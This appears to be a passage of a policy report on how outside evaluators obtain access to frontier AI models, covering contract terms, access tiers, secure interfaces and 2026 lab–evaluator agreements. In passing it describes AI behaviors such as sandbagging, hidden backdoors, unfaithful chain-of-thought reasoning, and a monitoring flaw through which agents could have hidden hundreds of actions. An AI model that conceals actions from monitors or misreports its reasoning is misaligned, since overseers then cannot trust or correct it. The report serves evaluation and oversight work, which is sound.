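Publication is often the hardest term to negotiate. Many US research universities will let a company read a draft for a month or two to look for its confidential information, but they won't let it decide whether the paper appears. They object on principle, because students need to publish their dissertations, and because of export law. The Export Administration Regulations don't cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research the university intends to publish and share freely. A company can check a draft for secrets it supplied without affecting this exemption, but if it can veto the paper, the university may lose the exemption and have to work out which foreign students may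 take part.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need OpenAI's approval before publishing results from pre-release model tests. Many university contracts offices would have to reject this requirement, though a company lawyer may see it as a routine precaution.

Ownership causes trouble because a company may start from its contractor agreement, which gives it everything contractors produce. In an evaluation, that would include the test questions and the code that scores the answers. The company could then train its next model on the questions, which would make the test useless for comparing models. The university can instead keep the test and give the company a license to use the findings to fix its model. If federal money paid for part of the work, the Bayh-Dole Act may prevent the university from signing over an invention.

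Liability can hold up a contract even when the researchers agree on everything else. State law prevents many public universities from promising to cover a company's losses. A study with human participants, such as one measuring how much a model helps novices, usually also needs approval from the university's ethics board. Little public evidence shows how long contract negotiations and ethics approval take for AI research, but a graduate student with one year left may not be able to wait.

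### Staff time

Anthropic made the best-known complaint about staff time, saying in 2023 that its work with ARC had taken staff away from its own evaluations. A participant, apparently on the evaluators' side, later attributed the difficulty to practical problems. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, while the evaluators needed a model that stayed online and could answer many requests. Keeping it running with the right access controls took a lot of work. Both organizations were also growing quickly and kept changing their contact people.

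If that account is right, much of the cost came from bad timing and wouldn't recur once Anthropic had a stable way to serve models to outsiders. But it is one person's recollection, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic also gave scientific help. Getting a model to perform near its limits is difficult, and most people who know how to do it work for AI companies.

Anthropic's other experiences suggest that the engineering time a test takes depends heavily on who runs it. One of the company's best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to set up BBQ, a public test for social bias. Anthropic also tried BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests, but dropped it because it was hard to install, slow to run and had bugs in some of its tests. Stanford's HELM team ran its own tests, which saved Anthropic's engineers the work, but the team could take months to evaluate a new model. A company that wants to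 save its engineers time should therefore give outsiders an account rather than offer to run their code.

Embedded evaluators need more help than that. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, expect them to take up the time of engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers. The company may have to vet them, give them laptops, provide supervised rooms and escort them to sensitive systems. A large developer at least has procedures for much of this, because it does the same for new employees.

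The first embedded assessments were small. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents in March 2026. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, which used roughly $400,000 of API credits. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to outweigh the costs substantially, but they give no figures for either. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Nobody can show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack, but one such incident costs as much as many three-week visits.

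Evaluators may run out of staff before the companies do. According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, METR decided not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. These assessments take up a lot of a small organization's year. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, took 18 weeks.

### Short tests and changing models

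Slow approval does the most harm when the release date is fixed, because every extra week of paperwork comes out of the testing time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

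Some evaluators get longer access. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys, OpenAI's longest period of continuous access before a release was more than two weeks. One company reported more than five weeks in the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These are the longest periods any evaluator got, so others may have had much less.

Limits on how fast evaluators can query the model further reduce how much testing they can do in the time available. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said in the 2026 survey that they gave testers higher limits than ordinary customers but still capped them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added that the limit can depend on what is technically feasible, which is plausible for an unreleased model that runs on only a few machines.

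Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluator has 200 tasks, tries each one 10 times and uses 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, for a total of 1 billion tokens. With a cap of 2 million tokens a minute, the test takes a little over eight hours. With a cap of 100,000 a minute, it takes almost seven days, so an evaluator with a week of access has no time to repeat the test if a bug spoils the first run.

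Longer access also has a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model, and the evaluator's results would then describe a version that nobody will use. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety evaluations and the release, and that the summary published with the model hadn't mentioned them. Outsiders can't judge whether such changes matter without knowing what they were. OpenAI gave outside testers both early versions and final candidates of GPT-5.5. Evaluators who get both can do the slow work early and then repeat a sample of it on the final version.

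Academics who use released models have a similar problem. Harrington and Vermeulen interviewed researchers and concluded that most developers didn't give enough information about model versions or the filters around a model for others to reproduce a study. For example, OpenAI's and Google's image generators added text to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Someone measuring bias in those pictures would have been measuring the effect of the added text as well as the model.

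The 2026 paper *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models. That seems right for results that other scientists need to reproduce. But someone who wants to know whether a particular product is dangerous has to test that product, even if it is closed.

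### Why the same evaluators keep getting in

Much of the approval work is the same for a two-week project as for a two-year one. Suppose each agreement takes 300 hours of the company's staff time. If one evaluator does six projects under a single agreement, that works out to 50 hours per project. Six academics who do one project each require six agreements, which take 1,800 hours in total.

Support during the work narrows the gap, because every project needs it. The table assumes that each project needs 200 hours of support, that a standard contract would cut each agreement to 100 hours, and that an intermediary would need one full agreement with the company plus 20 hours for each researcher. All the numbers are illustrative.

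| Arrangement for six projects | Hours on agreements | Hours on support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeat evaluator | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Six academics, separate contracts | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Six academics, standard contract | 600 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Six academics, one intermediary | 420 | 1,200 | 1,620 |

With support included, each academic project takes twice as many hours as one from the repeat evaluator, rather than six times as many. A manager with 1,500 hours could still host six projects from the repeat evaluator but only three from academics with separate contracts, and could choose the repeat evaluator for that reason alone.

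Repeat evaluators also learn how the company's systems work, so their sixth project will probably be better than their first. But they have more to lose if the company stops inviting them. Six separate groups are also more likely to ask questions the company hadn't thought of. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. If only a few evaluators can afford access, each company's goodwill matters even more to them.

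Researchers from poorer institutions are the most likely to miss out on access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditing work was concentrated in well-resourced places and auditors were short of shared standards, tools and legal protection. A large nonprofit can pay a lawyer to negotiate with OpenAI, while a researcher at a small university may have to wait for a contracts office that has never handled such an agreement.

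### Standard contracts and intermediaries

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually write a separate contract for each evaluator and that the public rarely sees the terms. It calls for standard terms of engagement, mainly so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. Standard terms would also save time.

Since 1995, universities that want to exchange cells or other biological materials have been able to sign a common agreement once and then use a short letter for each exchange. This works well because one shipment of cells raises much the same questions as another. Requests for access to AI models vary more, so a standard contract would probably work best for common ones, such as higher query limits on a released model. Companies would still need to negotiate access to weights or internal records.

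The British experience suggests that a template contract won't end negotiation. Since 2005, the UK government has offered model contracts for research between universities and companies, called the Lambert agreements. The several versions differ in who owns the results. A 2013 review found that negotiators often borrowed from them instead of signing them unchanged. Even so, lawyers have less to negotiate when they start from the same text.

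A company can save time without changing its contracts by appointing one employee to coordinate each assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest such a liaison in their paper on dangerous-capability tests. A liaison would have helped Anthropic and ARC, provided the same person stayed in the job.

An intermediary would go further by checking researchers' credentials, managing their accounts and answering routine questions. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an independent intermediary, partly because companies can now favor research that suits them. The US government's National AI Research Resource pilot already does part of this job. Researchers apply through the National Science Foundation for computing power and model credits, which companies donate. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social impact. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research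 on model safety. A company can therefore still influence the research even when someone else chooses the researchers.

For models with downloadable weights, a shared service can take over the engineering as well. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States runs such models and gives researchers free access to their internal states, so each university doesn't need its own large computers. A similar service for closed models would have to persuade competing companies to trust it with their secrets, and it would be an attractive target for thieves. It would also need its own staff, who aren't included in the table. If it had too few, researchers would end up waiting for the service instead of the company.

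### Telling a legal obstacle from a convenient one

A company that doesn't want to give outsiders access can cite legal risk, and a researcher usually can't check whether the real reason is something else, such as a shortage of engineers or fear of bad press. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), the researchers prepared interview questions about what stops organizations from reporting evaluations, with time, legal risk, harm to reputation and resources as possible answers, and about which obstacle was most pressing. A researcher whose request is refused can also ask the company which obstacle is most pressing. If the company has no engineer free until March, that is a good reason, and the researcher will know when to ask again.

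If the reason is legal, the company should be able to name the law or contract. Its lawyers' advice is privileged, but it can cite an export rule or a promise to a customer without revealing that advice. Some objections are sincere but have no legal basis. Developers reportedly hesitated to give the UK institute early access because other countries might then ask for the same. No law forbids setting that precedent, although it could become expensive.

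The company should also be able to say what could go wrong and who would be hurt. "We have to protect our intellectual property" could justify refusing almost anything. A more specific objection is that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words could work out details of the model's design, as researchers have shown. A company may not be able to describe a secret fully without giving it away, but it can usually say what kind of secret it is and who would benefit from learning it.

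When a company refuses a request for access, offering an alternative is often the best sign of good faith. For example, if export rules prevent a foreign researcher from seeing source code, a colleague who is a US citizen may be able to read it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give embedded evaluators any further information they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and that companies tell them the reason.

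Finally, the company should treat friendly and critical researchers alike. Suppose two university teams want to run the same test with the same security. If the company gives access to the team that praised its last model but cites privacy to refuse the team that criticized it, privacy probably isn't the real reason. Outsiders rarely see both requests, so a company could help by publishing how many requests it receives, how long it takes to decide and why it refuses, without naming anyone.

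Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with other outsiders, such as financial auditors, possible buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their systems. If a possible buyer's advisers may read a document under a confidentiality agreement, secrecy alone is a weak reason to keep it from an evaluator who would sign the same agreement. But a buyer's advisers don't normally publish what they find, so the company may reasonably ask an evaluator to accept extra terms.

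Suppose a researcher asks to read user conversations to check whether a company's monitoring works. One company replies that European data protection law and two customer contracts prevent it from sharing the originals, and offers 5,000 conversations without names. Another says its lawyers have concerns and offers nothing. The second company may have the same problem, and its sponsor may have passed on a one-line answer from a busy lawyer. The researcher should ask once more, naming the law that likely applies and proposing conversations without names. If the company still gives no reason, and has given similar data to a friendlier researcher, the legal concern is probably an excuse.

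## Choosing how much access to give

Lawyers and security staff have less to object to when a researcher asks only for the access necessary to answer the research question. But if the researcher asks for too little, the company may go through a long review for a test that can't answer it. It helps to decide first what claim the researcher wants the test to support.

In a proposal published after the Hugging Face attack, METR matched each question investigators might ask to the access they would need to answer it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, investigators would run the models themselves to see whether they misbehave again in similar situations. They would reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts and interviews with staff. They would also have an AI model search the training data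 to learn how often similar things had happened in training. The most expensive question to answer is which part of the training caused the behavior, because it requires removing that part, retraining the model and comparing the results.

Researchers can answer some questions without access to the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drew partly on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a copy of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version lacks. Researchers checking whether a company followed its own release procedure need records like these more than faster access to the model.

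Researchers usually describe access as black-box, gray-box or white-box. With black-box access, evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, and with white-box access they can also inspect and change its internals. People disagree about what gray-box access means. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on dangerous-capability tests, use the term for a limited view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI incidents, uses it for access to the logs, prompts and records of a deployed system, with no view of the internals. An evaluator who was promised "gray-box access" could get either, so an agreement should list exactly what the evaluator will have access to.

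### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues consider model access, information and time separately and combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Evaluators see more of the model's workings at the higher levels. *Log-probabilities* show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. *Activations* are the numbers that pass through the model as it produces an answer, and *gradients* show how a small change to those numbers would change the result. *Filters* are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers.

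| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw chains of thought, filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluators' own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning toward any goal, the filters themselves |
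| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, topics in the training data, the design and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | How the company ran its internal tests, detailed settings of the product | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, the filters' thresholds, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
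| EU standard | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

AL1 gives evaluators much more access than customers get. Evaluators can say whether ordinary methods turned up a dangerous ability, which may be enough for a minor update. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that only a particular phrase sets off, because they would have to guess the phrase. The main security risk is the helpful-only version, which would help anyone who stole the evaluator's login. Such theft is a realistic worry. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, though only for public models.

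With AL2, evaluators can find out whether a model lacks an ability or refuses to use it, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals. Evaluators can still miss behavior that their training examples don't bring out. Log-probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and the evaluators' notes on how they got past the safeguards would be useful to an attacker. In a lawsuit, those notes would also show which weaknesses the company had heard about.

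Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. That seems right for fine-tuning and log-probabilities, which companies have already offered on some models. A company that sells a feature to customers has a weak case for keeping it from evaluators, although it can reasonably be more careful with an unreleased model.

AL3 gives evaluators the best chance of detecting concealed capabilities, because they can look inside the model for signs that contradict its answers. They still can't prove that nothing is hidden, since nobody can fully interpret a large model's internals. With enough activations and gradients, a dishonest evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. The added documents also raise legal problems, because training data may contain personal information and copyrighted work, and internal reports may include legal advice.

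In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outsiders had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. Most of the evidence for those methods came from models with public weights. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, analyze its models' internals. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work, because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

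A company can combine different levels of access. If it can't give evaluators more time, it can give them log-probabilities, which let them get a reliable result from fewer samples. If it worries about sharing documents, it can share fewer and offer deeper access to the model. But even a complete description of the training data won't help evaluators much in finding a backdoor if they can't examine the model's internals, and evaluators with three days can't do much with a thousand pages of internal reports.

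### What the EU code means by "appropriate"

The three levels are an attempt to explain the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories. Under the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories promise evaluators "adequate" access. This includes activations, gradients, log-probabilities or similar raw outputs, and chains of thought "as appropriate", along with the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

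The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A company can meet this definition by using best practice (the methods that developers accept as the best available), the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to these three standards.

The matching is a useful estimate of where the industry stood in January 2026, but a company shouldn't treat it as a choice of three ways to comply. Charnock and colleagues say that best practice isn't necessarily enough. The code requires access that suits the purpose, so a signatory would have trouble defending AL1 if it refused activations for a test that can't work without them. Companies can also use the word "necessary" to justify giving less access, because few evaluators could show that they need white-box access to check a minor update.

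The levels will also shift as companies change what they offer. If several developers let outsiders study their models' internals, white-box access will stop being innovative. AL1 already requires more than some evaluators get. A signatory that gives evaluators a week falls well short of the code's usual 20 business days, even if the access is otherwise good.

### Why too little access makes a model look safe

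Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 dangerous tasks. The version on sale refuses 45 of them, so an evaluator with a customer's access reports a score of 15. A second evaluator gets the helpful-only version but has no time to fix a bug in the test software, and reports 40. A third has a month and can fine-tune the model, and reports 60. All three reported honestly, but a criminal who found a way around the refusals would have a model that can solve all 60.

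Most limits on access make a model score below its true ability. A refusal, a filter, a bug and deliberate underperformance all look like a lack of ability to someone who sees only the model's answers.

Rare behavior is also hard to find by sampling. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 answers. A product that answers 10 million such questions a day would do it about 1,000 times daily. If the behavior shows up in a single word, such as a "yes" to a forbidden request, an evaluator who can see the model's log-probabilities can read the one-in-10,000 chance from a single query. This works less well for behavior that the model could express in many ways.

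Limited access can occasionally make a model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator who doesn't know that the test questions were in the training data may mistake memorized answers for skill. One who tests just the helpful-only version may also overstate the danger of the product, which has safeguards. Companies therefore have their own reasons to share information about training and safeguards.

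### How far a report vouches for the company

Even perfect access to one model leaves much of the company unexamined. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much a reader can rely on the conclusion of a company-wide audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
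|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Auditors repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
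| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The AALs don't correspond exactly to the access levels. AAL-1, for example, already includes some of the raw scores that Charnock and colleagues class as gray-box. More importantly, an evaluator could have full white-box access to one model and still not know whether the company uses a more dangerous one internally. Someone reading a report should therefore ask both how much access the evaluator had to the model and how much they could see of the company.

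Legal risk grows as auditors see more of the company. AAL-1 relies heavily on the company's written statements, which can embarrass it if they turn out to be false. AAL-2 adds decision records and interviews, which may show what managers knew before an accident. At AAL-3, auditors continuously read internal messages about safety, so the company has to withhold legal advice from them. They also need white-box access to every model, which brings all the security risks of AL3. AAL-4 adds several independent teams and unannounced inspections, and each team is another possible source of a leak.

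Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time.

OpenAI's November agreements fall roughly around the two lower levels. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, which is long enough for AAL-2. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak with. OpenAI can also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mowshowitz adds that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

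That last rule reasonably aims to keep one employee's mistake from becoming a finding. But AAL-2 auditors are supposed to base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so none could reach the AAL-2 conclusion in the table.

METR suggested in October that evaluators running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. When a company offers less, evaluators can ask how its own staff would answer the question under the same limits. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw an unfavorable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason.

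### Keeping the secrets inside the company

Much of the risk at higher levels of access comes from copies of sensitive material leaving the company. A company can often give deeper access if it keeps that material in-house.

*A restricted interface* lets evaluators send requests to the company's servers and get results back without holding the weights. This can work even for activations. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, each stored in two bytes, would produce 2 megabytes of activations per word fragment, or 20 terabytes for 10,000 answers of 1,000 fragments each. Few evaluators would want to download that much data. They can instead upload a small program that examines the activations on the company's machines and returns one number per answer.

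Engineers have to build and maintain such an interface, and evaluators can do only what the engineers allowed for. The company can also watch the tests and later train its models to pass them. Signatories of the EU code promise not to store or analyze evaluators' test runs without permission, but security staff want a record of who did what. A sensible compromise is to log accounts, times and amounts of data but not the questions and answers. The code also suggests limiting the rate of output to make stealing weights harder, but this also slows down honest evaluators.

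*On-site reading* suits internal records. Evaluators read in a supervised room or on a monitored company laptop and take away only approved notes. Lawyers use similar "clean rooms" when one company considers buying another. The company pays for rooms, equipment and supervision, while evaluators have to travel and give up time. The arrangement protects the files, but evaluators could still reveal what they remember.

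The amount of material can be a bigger problem than having to read it on site. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research had so much to read in six days that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. A company that offers on-site reading should provide good search tools and enough days to use them.

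*A secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer chip that runs only code both parties have agreed on and can prove which code it ran. The company can't see the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator can't see the weights. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. According to Charnock and colleagues, everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably. Someone also has to check the output as it leaves the enclave, because badly chosen code could reveal a secret in it.

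*Having company staff run the queries* is the easiest arrangement to set up. If an evaluator wants to know how often a model cheated during training, an employee can run the search and report the number without showing anyone the data. This takes the employee's time, and the evaluator has to trust the answer. An evaluator can reduce the need for trust by watching the employee run the search, asking for a random sample of the results, or adding a few test records to see whether the search finds them. A company can also confirm or deny something in writing. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own results. A statement like that takes almost no effort, but its reliability depends on the person who signs it.

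*Publicly released weights* let anyone with suitable computers inspect and change the model's internals without permission, and let other scientists repeat the work. But the company permanently gives up control. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* acknowledges that once the weights are public, OpenAI can't revoke access or add protections if attackers retrain the model to cause harm.

Researchers also learn less about closed models from studying released weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its weights, said its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Researchers can develop a method on a model that close, but they can't assume that a closed model will give the same results, especially since its developer trained it differently.

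### An example

Suppose an academic wants to test whether a commercial model's stated reasoning matches its internal computation. The result would also matter to evaluators who read a model's chain of thought to catch sandbagging, because they assume that the two match.

The academic should start with a model whose weights are public, such as gpt-oss. If the goal is only to show that some capable models misreport their reasoning, such a model may be enough, and no company lawyer needs to be involved. But if the academic wants to make a claim about a particular closed model, they have to test that model.

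Some of the work needs only the model's answers and its raw chain of thought. The academic can add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and see whether the model switches to B without mentioning the professor. When Anthropic's researchers ran this kind of test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used one. The academic can also change a step in the written reasoning and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, that step probably didn't matter.

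These tests can reveal a mismatch, but they can't rule one out. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one path inside the model approximated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model gave a reply that described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer was correct and the explanation was plausible, so the text alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

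To go further, the academic needs activations. They could check whether the model's final answer is set before it writes any reasoning by training a small program to predict that answer from the activations at the end of the question. Accurate predictions show that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the academic also has to replace those activations with ones from another question and see whether the final answer changes.

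The academic therefore needs only one fixed version of the model, its raw chain of thought, the ability to edit that text and let the model continue, and a restricted interface for reading and replacing activations. The academic doesn't need weights, gradients, fine-tuning, training data, user conversations or a helpful-only version. The questions can be limited to general knowledge and arithmetic. Charnock and colleagues would class changing activations as white-box access, which belongs to AL3, but the academic needs less information than even AL1 provides. With 500 questions and measurements at ten depths in the model, the prediction test would produce only 5,000 scores.

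The company's counsel would probably still raise several objections:

- Rivals could learn from the raw chains of thought, or use them to train their own models. The academic can offer to publish short extracts after the company has checked them for secrets.
- The activations could reveal the model's design. The interface can return only scores and describe each depth as a percentage, which hides the number of layers.
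- The academic's code would run close to the company's most valuable secret. Security staff can review it first, but they will then know how the test works. The academic should ask that they not pass it on to the people who train the model.
- Export controls may cover what a foreign student on the project sees.
- The result might contradict what the company has said in public, for example that it can catch misbehavior by reading its models' reasoning.

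The last objection is the hardest to address because no interface can remove it. If the company refuses access only for this reason, it is protecting the claim rather than a secret.

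## Writing the agreement

Once both sides know what access a test needs, they have to agree in writing on who may see, keep and publish what. The hardest clauses deal with results the company won't like, and they are easier to negotiate before anyone has such a result.

### What evaluators and companies asked for

In the open letter of September 18, 2026, AI Evaluator Forum listed five minimum conditions for embedded work:

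1. Evaluators control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No AI company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
2. The company brings in several organizations with different expertise. They may say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to redact, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
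4. The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and evaluators can count on their funding continuing.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, apart from data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff one-on-one.

More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, according to Reuters. The companies had already said similar things in public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

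Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither answer really contradicts the two sources. Anthropic was describing its current talks and conceded that it wanted approval rights over new firms, and a company can control much of a report through redactions alone.

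On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms with METR the next day.

### Terms that companies have accepted

METR's Frontier Risk Report shows what four competing companies could agree to in early 2026. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered a detailed questionnaire about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which nonpublic facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report and, as a courtesy, sent the companies a draft a week before publishing in May.

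The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymize nonpublic facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

OpenAI's terms that summer were stricter. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

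Anthropic's October terms divide evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. The one with METR covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model attempts tasks and gets a score for each attempt.

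| Agreement | What evaluators can see | Publication | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, raw chains of thought, answers about internal AI use | No company approval, but companies could redact their own information | Companies could withdraw silently |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Internal code, documentation, some technical staff | Broad summary, with redactions by OpenAI | Evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
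| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve | SecureBio reviews one chapter of a risk report |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact | Less than employee-like access |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | No approval, but Anthropic can make narrow redactions | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
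| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavorable | Facts learned from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI says reports will follow | The two sides haven't settled the scope of a second assessment |
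| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing public about internal-only models | Six weeks |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns | Meant to help OpenAI improve its models |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. The November agreements are short pilots, and OpenAI limits which employees the evaluators can talk to. OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehavior METR had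 proposed.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised access.

The more generous reading is that OpenAI has started with work it can manage. Boise State Public Radio reported that the company told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It plans to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the nonprofits OpenAI had subpoenaed, called METR's work extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step.

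By the standard of what Altman said, the critics are right. OpenAI's point about missing standards is also weaker because Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly this kind of access a month earlier. But the terms are better than those of OpenAI's summer pilot, because Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions, which METR and Redwood couldn't do independently. "First phase" will be a fair description if the second round, for Transluce and METR, goes ahead with wider access.

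### Scope and access

A company doesn't want an evaluator who came to study one problem to start looking through the rest of the business. Evaluators need room to follow a surprising result. Apollo's agreement deals with this by naming four claims to test:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert OpenAI's controls.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behavior.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
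- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This works better than a list of tasks because evaluators can change their methods without renegotiating. It also lets readers see which questions the evaluators never asked.

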